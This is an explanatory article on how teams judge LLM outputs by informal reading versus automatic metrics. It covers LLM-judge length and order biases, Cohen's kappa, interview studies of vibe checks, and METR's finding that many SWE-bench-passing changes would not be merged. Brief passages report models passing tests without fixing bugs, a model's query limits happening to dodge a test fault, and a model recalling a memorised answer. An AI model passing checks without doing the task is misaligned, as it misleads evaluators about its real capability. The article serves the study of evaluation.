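# Practitioners' judgement and automatic metrics in evaluating AI model behaviour

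## What does it mean to judge a model by reading its outputs?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text, computer code and, increasingly, actions in other software. People who build products on them constantly switch to newer models or reword the prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with the user's question. After each change, somebody has to decide whether the product got better or worse, by computing a score or by reading what the model wrote and forming an opinion. Many teams do both, and sometimes the results conflict.

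Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds. An engineer adds a line to the prompt asking for as much detail as possible. The team's test uses a second model to compare each new answer with the old one, and the new answers win 64% of the time. A colleague reads thirty of the new answers and thinks the assistant has got worse, because the date the money arrives has moved from the first sentence to the fourth paragraph, after a short history of the refund policy.

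The company is invented, but a real benchmark produces a similar score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examined a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when the researchers told it to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise. Some of the longer answers may have been better, but quality alone is unlikely to explain a 41-point difference caused by one sentence about length.

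*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who build LLM products, defines four terms that help clarify what the engineer and the colleague disagree about. A construct is the quality one wants to know about, in this case helpfulness to a customer waiting for money. A measurement is any way of making the construct observable, such as a satisfaction rating or an expert's opinion. A metric is a measurement that produces a number, so the win rate is a metric but expert judgement is not. A criterion is the standard that counts as good enough. The paper's example is "F1 > 0.95", where F1 combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its finds that are true. The refund team's criterion might be "ship anything that wins more than 55% of comparisons".

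By these definitions, the colleague's reading and the win rate are both measurements of helpfulness, and either can be a bad one. The second model may be rewarding length. The team may never have settled whether "helpful" means thorough or quick, and a better test won't fix that because the problem is in the construct. The 55% threshold may also be too low. If the colleague marks each answer as good or bad and counts the marks, she has a number too, but no written rule that would let someone else reach the same count.

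Teams often break a vague construct into parts they can check. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests that "helpful" could mean responding within five seconds, giving next steps the user can act on, and avoiding jargon. An answer about a refund could meet all three criteria and still make the date hard to find. The choice of parts matters, as Commey's tests of two small open models show. Stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract structured data. But adding some generic rules made them worse at answering from supplied documents with proper citations, and in the worst case one model fell from 26 passes out of 30 to 9. Thirty cases per task are too few to show how often this happens, but a team that tested only extraction would have missed the decline.

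It is also hard to say what "good" means before seeing any outputs. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked eight industry professionals to write criteria for judging news headlines. One struggled because he had to write his criteria before seeing any headlines. Another found it hard to work out, even in their own mind, what makes a headline good.

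### Four sources of evidence

An automatic grader is a program that marks each output as passing or failing. It might run a set of software tests, or check that a refund record now exists in a database. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends such graders wherever the task allows them, since they are fast, cheap and give the same verdict every time. They are also brittle. The guide mentions a test that penalised the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

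Programs of that kind are little use for judging whether a letter is tactful, so teams turn to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs. LLM judges can grade open-ended prose and cost far less than people, but they have faults that are now fairly well documented. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, even though winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. When length was held nearly fixed, the longer summary won 57%. The researchers then showed each pair in both orders and made the judge pick a winner each time. The verdict flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Swapping the order can't change which summary is better,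 so at least one verdict was wrong for every flipped pair.

Not every judge has the same weakness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) asked several models to choose between original answers and versions padded with filler. Three leaned towards the padded versions, while a Claude model leaned slightly against them. A team can correct a bias it knows about. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how the two answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and recomputed the win rate. Across the three prompts, the baseline model's win rate had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and after the correction it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected ranking of models also came closer to the one on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models (the rank correlation rose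 from 0.94 to 0.98). However, the correction only works for length, and the researchers had to suspect a length bias before they could correct it.

User statistics, such as thumbs-up clicks, complaints and the number of returning customers, come from people using the product. The cleanest come from A/B tests, which give two versions of the product to random groups of users and compare their behaviour. Anthropic says A/B tests measure real outcomes, but they take days or weeks and reveal little about why a result changed. Clicks and complaints arrive sooner, but they come from the minority of users who give feedback and lean towards severe problems. A thumbs-up also shows only that a user liked an answer, which may still be wrong.

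Finally, somebody can read. The reader opens transcripts, the full records of a model's messages and actions in a conversation or task, and judges what happened. In its loosest form, where a person tries a few prompts of their own and goes by impression, practitioners call this a vibe check. Reading is slow, covers little ground and gets worse as the reader tires. It can also reveal that one of the other measurements is broken, which is why Anthropic's staff write that they "do not take eval scores at face value" until someone has read some transcripts. ("Eval" is the trade's word for a test of an AI system.)

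### Three kinds of reader

It matters who reads the outputs. A practitioner is someone who builds, tests or studies a model and judges its outputs from experience. The colleague in the refund story is one, and thirty outputs is a normal number for her to read. In their guide *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise product teams to spend half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change, and to let one domain expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", have the final say on quality.

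A crowd worker is a member of the public whom researchers recruit and pay through an online platform. Crowd workers usually know nothing about the product and often little about the subject. Their advantage is that many of them can rate the same output, so the researcher can average the ratings or take the majority view.

Trained expert annotators know the subject and follow written guidelines. Several of them label the same items independently, and someone measures how much they agree.

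A practitioner may understand the system better than any hired annotator, or know the domain as well as the best of them, and still work without those safeguards. The refund colleague has no guidelines, so nobody can tell whether she would fail the same answers next month. She also has no second rater. She may well be right about the assistant, but nobody has checked her past verdicts to measure how often she is wrong. Relying on a single "dictator" does spare a small company a lot of arguing, which is a real benefit, but it also removes the easiest way to notice that a verdict depends on who read the outputs.

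### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to check a reader is to bring in another one and see how often they agree. The raw percentage can flatter them badly. Say two readers each mark the same 100 outputs as pass or fail, with these results:

| | Reader B passes | Reader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A passes | 70 | 10 |
| Reader A fails | 10 | 10 |

Two people judge the same 100 outputs. They give the same verdict on 80, so their raw agreement is 80%. But each of them passes 80 of the outputs. If they passed outputs at random at that rate, without reading them, they would both pass an output 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance alone would produce 68% agreement.

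Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure for two raters, is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the readers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both readers had passed 40 outputs, both had failed another 40, and they had disagreed on the other 20, with each reader passing 10 of them, raw agreement would still be 80%. But the agreement expected by chance would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.6.

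The low figure reflects poor agreement on failures, which are usually what a team reads outputs to find. The two readers failed 30 outputs between them, but both failed only 10 of those. A third person who passed every output without reading it would also agree with reader A 80% of the time, but with a kappa of zero.

Published studies show the same gap between percentage agreement and kappa. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, a domain expert relabelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, for a kappa of 0.73. Individual crowd workers agreed with each other much less, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.47.

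In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and LLMs judge the same 200 conversations, in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements on a rating scale more than small ones. The median across 21 questions was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between experts and an LLM, and the LLMs were more reliable than the crowd workers. Agreement between experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the questions. It was high when they could point to something in the text, such as a question inviting the speaker to say more, and low when they had to guess what somebody understood or intended. Judging whether a model has got worse seems more like the second kind of task.

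Those results are a reason not to assume that the human is right whenever a human and a machine disagree. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) provides similar evidence. It had 468 crowd workers rate 900 assistant responses. Each worker agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32 on alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa), while an LLM judge agreed better with the crowd's average (0.58). The researchers, acting as practitioners, then read the cases where the crowd and the LLM disagreed to decide which was right, and they tended to side with the LLM.

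Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently classified texts from 14 political science studies under written rules, and had 13 LLMs do the same. The models disagreed most on the texts that had also divided the three researchers, and clarifying a vague rule raised agreement among both humans and models. So a low kappa may come from unclear instructions rather than careless readers. A high kappa doesn't show that the readers are right, since two people with the same blind spot can miss the same things.

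None of this settles what the refund team should do, and real teams have made mistakes in both directions. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of a talk by Anthropic's Marius Buleandra, describes a newer model that beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Buleandra read the transcripts before reporting the result. He found that the new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Once he fixed the fault, much of the gain disappeared.

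In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction to its coding assistant's prompt that capped the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing and the team's chosen evals had found no problem. After users complained about the product's quality, engineers ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop, and they removed the instruction four days after shipping it. These engineers found a fault by running more evals, whereas Buleandra found a misleading score by reading. When a reading and a score conflict, which deserves more weight, and why?

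## How common is this practice, and why do teams use it?

Most teams read their model's outputs, and any team that does can find that its judgement conflicts with a score. It is harder to say how many teams trust their judgement over the score, because the surveys on the subject asked different questions and all relied on people who chose to answer.

Practitioners were already judging outputs by reading them before ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who worked on natural language generation (NLG), the field that builds programs that write text, and surveyed 61. In the survey, 77% of respondents often read outputs themselves, but only 38% of those readers used a formal method. 71% of respondents considered inspection by practitioners reliable, compared with 56% for crowd workers and 50% for automatic metrics. Van der Maden and colleagues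 later cited the 71% as trust in reading over automation. But respondents could rate several methods as reliable, and more of them (89%) chose data on how people use the system. Most respondents were also academics, who write papers more often than they release products.

For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people from product teams at Microsoft and emailed a survey to 12,878. Fewer than 3% replied, and only 182 of the 332 responses were about LLM features. Of those 182 respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in testing, a figure sometimes miscited as a share of working hours, and 36.3% said their team lacked proper ways to evaluate. One interviewee said the manual work is hard to automate because "it requires us to keep our brain on".

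About half the respondents at Microsoft had tried LLM judges, and some teams combined them with human reading by having a judge mark the outputs first and a person check its verdicts. Privacy rules prevented some developers from reading customers' conversations, which were what they most wanted to read. A quarter of respondents had tried having an LLM read the conversations instead and report on their quality.

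*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures from a survey of people building agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Among 86 agents in use or on trial, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Three quarters of teams did without formal benchmarks and relied on A/B tests or expert feedback. However, "human evaluation" may include both an expert approving each piece of work and a developer trying a few prompts. The researchers warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common anything is.

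### What people do in a vibe check

For a closer look at the practice, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five staff to Fortune 500 companies, and nearly all of them built products on models that somebody else had trained. The researchers sorted what they heard into ten evaluation practices:

| Practice | Participants who described it (of 19) |
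|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with domain experts during development | 15 |
| Turning vague qualities into things they could check | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Getting colleagues to agree on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Vibe checks | 12 |
| Turning one-off tests into reusable tools | 11 |
| Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |
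| Recording and sharing methods | 6 |

Vibe checks were usually the first method used, although they are seventh on the list. One participant called them "irreplaceable". Most of the twelve struggled to explain what they did beyond consulting a gut feeling, and only three could describe it with any clarity.

The most careful of these practitioners was building an assistant for creative writers. She ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters and asked whether a real person would talk like each reply, and whether that character would. She scored each reply out of ten in what she called a gigantic spreadsheet to see which prompt did best, but still said the result was "based on vibes".

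Others used the vibe check to find out what they should test. A data scientist working on tools for law enforcement tried some prompts by hand to learn what to look for. He then generated many more responses, with different models and settings, for users to rate. Another participant showed his team a deliberately imperfect prototype so they would see the errors and start thinking about how to contain them.

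### Scores that nobody can act on

Thirteen of the 19 had tried automated tests, and few were happy with them. None tested their product on a large general benchmark such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions. One described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for his purposes, though several looked at public leaderboards to narrow down which models to try.

The participants' complaints are easier to understand given what they were building. A developer of software that writes up medical consultations pointed out that one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a clinical report. A score that counts how many words match a reference text would barely drop because of that mistake. A participant working on legal research found thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks no better, since an answer can be wrong in several specific ways and a click doesn't show which. Only three participants used LLM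 judges, and one of the others had rejected them as a "black box".

Teams also face what van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap, where they have evaluation results but can't work out what to change. Seventeen of the 19 participants described it. At one participant's company, the designers, product managers and engineers couldn't agree on what to evaluate. They settled on groundedness, meaning whether an answer is supported by the customer's documents, because they objected to it least. The participant then asked what the team would do if the score came out at 0.5, and the best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. When she asked whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product, nobody replied.

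A poor answer from an LLM product may come from the prompt, the model, the settings that control randomness, or the search step that picks documents for the model to read. A participant who sees a score of 4.6 out of ten doesn't know which of these to fix.

Teams that read outputs instead of measuring them can also misjudge how other people will respond. One team gave its chatbot to a range of testers, and a young Black woman said it seemed patronising. It hadn't seemed so to the people who built it. They accepted that she was right but still didn't know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Another participant watched a system do something only loosely related to what a user had asked. The technical staff thought it was a bug, but the user was delighted.

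### The same answers, judged by different people

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of vibe checks so far, and it looked at users of AI models as well as builders. It surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media sites such as X and Reddit. Of these, 82% had done a vibe check, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

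Both figures should be discounted. The survey defined a vibe check as judging a model by using it with one's own prompts or tasks, broadly enough to include almost anyone who has compared two chatbots on the same email. Nearly half the respondents were AI specialists, and 92% used AI tools every day. They were also volunteers, who probably enjoy testing models. When a model felt different from its scores, the survey results don't show whether the benchmark or the user was wrong. The respondents' criteria were more ordinary than the word "vibe" suggests, with 92% judging outputs on correctness, 59% on clarity and 41% on how well the answer fitted their way of working.

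The researchers also gathered 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news articles. Two LLMs picked out each case in which a reviewer tried a particular input and judged the result, and the researchers checked and corrected the list. (They chose the two LLMs, they admit in a footnote, by vibe-testing.)

The researchers used the survey and the comparisons to define a vibe check as a test in which the evaluator adapts both the prompts and the standards for judging the answers. They list seven input dimensions, including the type of task, the amount of real-world context in the prompt and the tightness of its constraints. The eleven output dimensions include correctness, clarity, tone and the mental effort an answer demands. A benchmark, by contrast, uses the same prompts and the same marking for everyone.

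To see whether the adaptation matters, Itzhak and colleagues automated it. They took 100 problems from each of two standard sets of short programming exercises and wrote profiles of four imaginary users. An LLM rewrote each problem as each user might have phrased it, and a pair of models answered. If only one answer passed the software tests, it won. Otherwise, LLM judges compared the two answers from the user's point of view on qualities such as clarity and tone, and the researchers weighted those verdicts by what that user cared about. As a control, they also reworded the problems without hinting at who was asking.

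These are the win rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model from the same company, on one of the two sets:

| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

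The original prompts were the same for all four users, so the difference between 0.03 and 0.91 in that column comes from the standards used to judge the answers. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the code, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor. The judges thought the first style suited an advanced developer and the second suited a beginner.

In the beginner's row, the prompts change but the standards stay the same. Once the wording made it clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won most of the comparisons. A company choosing a model for students could have tested GPT-5.1 with textbook prompts, found its answers too terse, and rejected the model its students would have preferred. Personalisation didn't always change the result, however. The larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba won 54% of the beginner's comparisons with the smaller one both before and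 after personalisation.

LLM judges made the choices, and no beginners took part. For this pairing, two of the three judges were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, the same models being compared. Agreement among the judges was modest (0.39 on a version of kappa for more than two raters). Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons, which the researchers had filtered to make them easier to annotate. On the original prompts, the students mostly agreed with the judges (kappa 0.78). Only eight of the comparisons used personalised prompts. Agreement on those was lower, and the researchers call that part inconclusive. The judges' own preferences may therefore have produced some of the reversal.

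Length may explain some of the result, since LLM judges often favour the longer text. It can't explain everything, because the advanced developer's judges strongly preferred the shorter answers. The experiment is good evidence that you can't say which model is better without specifying for whom, but it is weaker evidence about what actual beginners want.

### Why expert annotators are missing

Trained experts could settle many of these questions, and half of the respondents in Zhou and colleagues' survey listed expert annotators among their top three constraints. In the interview study, 15 of the 19 participants did talk to experts, but asking a lawyer to look over some answers is much less thorough than systematic expert annotation.

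Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, show how a team that wants to involve experts can end up without them. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks in summer 2025 inside a three-person university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Conditions were unusually favourable. The experts worked at the university's own teaching centre, the team paid them by the hour for their main tasks, and they trusted the project partly because it wasn't commercial.

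The team first wanted recordings of real consultations as examples of good advice. Recording would have required consent and might have put lecturers off, so the team staged a few conversations instead, but these yielded too little. It then built a simulated lecturer, and 18 experts typed more than 130 conversations with it. The experts found this repetitive, and one of them could manage only two or three conversations at a sitting.

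The team decided that relying on experts alone for evaluation would take too long and cost too much, so it planned to have experts set the criteria and an LLM judge apply them. The developers drafted criteria based on online guides to best practice, but the draft turned out to be generic. Pairs of experts revised it in three 90-minute workshops, and one expert later recalled struggling to work out whether they were evaluating the chatbot or the criteria.

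The team asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but the job proved too tedious. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The developers took over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria.

Perhaps they had, but one of the same developers had earlier admitted that "we are not experts in this domain", and a few hours of workshops is little training for someone standing in for people with years of experience. Scores from the LLM judge used alongside them could change when somebody altered its prompt.

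This is one team at one university, but the same obstacles appear elsewhere. Participants in the study by van der Maden and colleagues said that specialists were expensive to recruit and that colleagues they asked to test the product found it boring. Products also change faster than experts can label them, so the labels may describe answers that users no longer get. A manager at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues that after switching models or changing the prompt, "you have to go through everything again".

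Expert annotation also requires guidelines, which teams may not yet be able to write. One participant in the interview study said she didn't know what good looked like until people were using the product. Readers' standards can also shift as they read more outputs, a problem called criteria drift. These are adequate reasons to do without expert annotation for a tool that suggests newsletter names, but they are much weaker for one that writes clinical notes, where preventing mistakes may justify the expense of hiring experts.

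### A necessary adaptation or a stage to outgrow?

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal reading may be a necessary adaptation to LLMs, and that researchers should support it rather than try to replace it. They give four reasons. Companies use general-purpose models for specific jobs that general tests don't cover. Outputs vary from run to run and often have no agreed right answer. Teams get numbers from familiar metrics but can't tell from them what to do next. And new evaluation tools can take more effort to learn than they seem to save.

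Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Variation in a system's answers is an argument for metrics. If a system works two times in five, as one participant complained, evaluators learn very little from reading one answer and should run it many times and count the successes. Difficulty in learning the tools is also a weak reason, because somebody could make them easier to learn. The lack of an agreed right answer is a much better reason. When users disagree about whether a chatbot is patronising, no threshold will settle the matter, so someone has to listen to them and decide.

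On the other side, Willison (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, a post on his software blog, calls a robust approach to evals the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and those whose developers just hope they will work. Nahar and colleagues likewise describe manual testing as laborious and inefficient, and report on teams trying to automate more of it. Many of the interviewed practitioners would agree. One dismissed his team's methods as "not at all scientific", and most of those trying to make their checks more systematic hadn't got as far as they wanted. In Itzhak and colleagues' survey of volunteers, 83% said they would like tools that made vibe checks more structured or automatic.

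Van der Maden and colleagues also treat Zhou's paper as opposing their view, because it quotes a practitioner on an "in-between phase" in evaluation. The practitioner was describing people who used every automatic metric they could find, not predicting that people would stop reading model outputs.

The two camps hold fairly similar views and disagree mostly about how long a team can acceptably go without writing anything down. Van der Maden and colleagues claim only that reading may be necessary in some contexts, and they treat the move from vibe checks towards systematic evaluation as progress. In his post, Willison recommends advice by Husain, who advocates regular reading.

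Reiter (2026), who has worked in NLG since 1990, reports in *NLG Evaluation* that none of the 25 papers at the field's main conference in 1990 tested a hypothesis with numbers, whereas researchers now expect such tests. He thinks qualitative evaluation will matter more by 2036, partly because new models so quickly make old numbers obsolete. But he sees it as a supplement to measurement, and by qualitative evaluation he means interviews, focus groups and methodical error analysis, all of which require more than a reader's gut feeling.

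Teams therefore seem likely to keep reading model outputs, but they seem to stop doing it informally when they have the resources. The popularity of vibe checks is weak evidence that they work, because people would use such a quick, inexpensive method, available from the start of a project, even if it were often wrong. None of these studies measured how often a vibe check reached the right verdict. The argument that reading is necessary depends on whether it catches faults that scores miss, and testing that requires cases in which someone later found out what the model had actually done.

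## What do experienced readers find that automatic scores miss?

Software is a good place to look for such cases because automatic graders are strongest there and every large project has people who regularly decide whether a code change is good enough. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had some of these people review AI-written code that had already passed automatic tests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.

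The changes came from runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task starts from a bug report or request that somebody has since dealt with. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before that work, and writes a change. An automatic grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the change solves the problem, and the rest check that everything else still works.

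METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. Together they reviewed 296 code changes by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's tasks. They judged the code much as practitioners judge outputs, from experience and without a marking scheme, although they don't build AI models.

They reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave a main reason. They also estimated how far each change had got towards being mergeable. They couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the models to write any.

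METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change, because knowing this may affect how they judge it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers whether they would accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For a documentation update, 85.4% were willing if a human had written it and 66.9% if an AI had. METR's blinding was imperfect, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember how a colleague had fixed the same bug.

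On average, the grader's pass rate was 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were. Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't solve the problem at all, despite passing the tests.

The mix of faults differed from model to model, which a pass rate doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more often that its code passed without fixing the bug. Claude Opus 4 satisfied the maintainers only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet did, though more of its failures were working code that was badly written. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

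### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Overly strict reviewers could also produce a large gap between their judgements and the automatic scores. To see how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR treats that 68% as the best score anyone could expect:

adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / acceptance of merged human changes

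If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The grader's scores don't change, because it passes all the human changes.

Before the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that out of 100 attempts by a typical model in the study, about 58 passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23. The adjustment divides 23 by 0.68 to get 34, which leaves 24 attempts that passed the tests but weren't good enough to merge. That is about four in ten of the passing attempts, and METR describes this share as roughly half.

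The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad one. The second assumption favours the models. If maintainers accepted one bad change in ten, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean only about 41% of the changes were good.

The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Sampling error alone means the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error leave this out. Across that range, the average gap would be about 16 to 30 points. The grader was therefore too lenient, but the exact figure of 24 points is unreliable.

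The reviewers approved only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, which casts some doubt on their judgement too. Standards may have risen since then, but the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches. On average, the reviewers rated the human changes about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Fussiness over details can't explain the gap with the grader's scores, because when METR counted any change more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a pass, the models still scored only about half as well as they did with the grader.

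A single rejection is much weaker evidence than the average. On METR's assumptions, the maintainers rejected 35 of the typical model's 58 passing changes, and 11 of those 35 were good enough to merge. So when one experienced reviewer rejects a change that passed its tests, the reviewer is probably right, but there is about a one in three chance that the change was fine.

### How far the result reaches

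METR gave each model a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. Better prompting might have fixed many of the faults, and METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The study covers a single benchmark, with issues that are years old. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person did all the pytest reviews, so it is impossible to tell whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or the reviewer's.

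METR had made a smaller comparison seven months earlier, in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects used in METR's trial of developer productivity, and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged without further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but the staff estimated that each would still take 26 minutes to fix. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and in one the central function was wrong.

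That comparison is weaker evidence because the reviewers were METR's own researchers and knew that an AI had written the code. The tasks were also much bigger, with human versions that changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The change from "none" to "roughly half" therefore doesn't measure progress.

The newest model in the 2026 study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations out of date. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* series included no repeat of the study with newer models. The closest equivalent is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing down what they would require of a change before merging it. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

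Those scores show that the best models still often miss what maintainers want on hard tasks. They don't measure how often a maintainer would now reject an ordinary change that passes its tests, because Cognition deliberately made the tasks difficult and uses software and LLM judges to apply the maintainers' criteria. Cognition also ranks its own model on the benchmark.

The old complaint that models write weak tests may be out of date. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker* (2026) compares tests that Claude wrote for two open-source projects with human-written ones and finds that Claude's are not weaker, though the researchers couldn't find out how much people had revised Claude's tests in one of the projects. Models still struggle with work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable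 Tasks* (2026), METR asked recent models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

### A metric covers only part of the construct

The simplest reason for a gap like the one METR found is that tests check what code does now, while maintainers also care whether people can safely change it later.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark's first version. The maintainer of a C++ project wanted every warning to go through a new function, LOG_WARNING. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 kept sending the first line through the function and printing the rest directly to the screen. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that compares printed output would pass this code. But if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there, and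 the rest would still appear on the screen.

An experienced maintainer spots this problem because she has had to clean up after it before. Once she has described it, somebody can add a rule for it to the grader, as Cognition did. It is harder to think of the rule before anyone has seen the problem.

### An average hides rare, serious failures

Suppose two versions of the refund assistant each handle 99 of 100 conversations correctly. In the remaining one, the first version gets the customer's name wrong and the second sends the money to a stranger. Both score 99%. The medical software developer had a similar complaint about word-matching scores.

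Lu and colleagues tried to stop averages from hiding such failures by having maintainers mark some criteria as "blockers". A change that fails any blocker gets zero. With ten equally weighted criteria, a change that met nine but deleted users' data would score 90% on a plain average but zero under this scheme. Code that prints the right text but breaks the rule about LOG_WARNING also gets zero, because that rule is a blocker too. Blockers make the score reflect what the maintainer thinks is serious, and other people may disagree.

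A reader who sees the misdirected refund will know at once that it matters more than the wrong name, but she may well never see it. If one conversation in 100 goes badly wrong, someone who reads 30 at random has a 26% chance of seeing a bad one, and would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance. METR's maintainers could catch nearly everything they were able to recognise because they read every change that passed, which few product teams could do. To find rare failures, readers usually need to start from a complaint or a search.

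### The grader itself is faulty

METR's maintainers showed that SWE-bench Verified passes some bad work, and OpenAI found that it also fails some good work. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these problems.

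One task asks the model to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task. A model that solved the problem correctly but gave its function another name would fail before any check ran. In another task, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

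The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. The research group Epoch AI puts the share of flawed tasks lower, at between 5% and 10%. METR had its maintainers review some changes that the grader had failed, and found a valid one in only one of 27 tasks, though it hadn't picked those changes at random.

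OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the project in question, had added the parameter around version 4.1. The task is scored as a pass, and only someone who reads the reasoning can tell that the model was recalling the answer.

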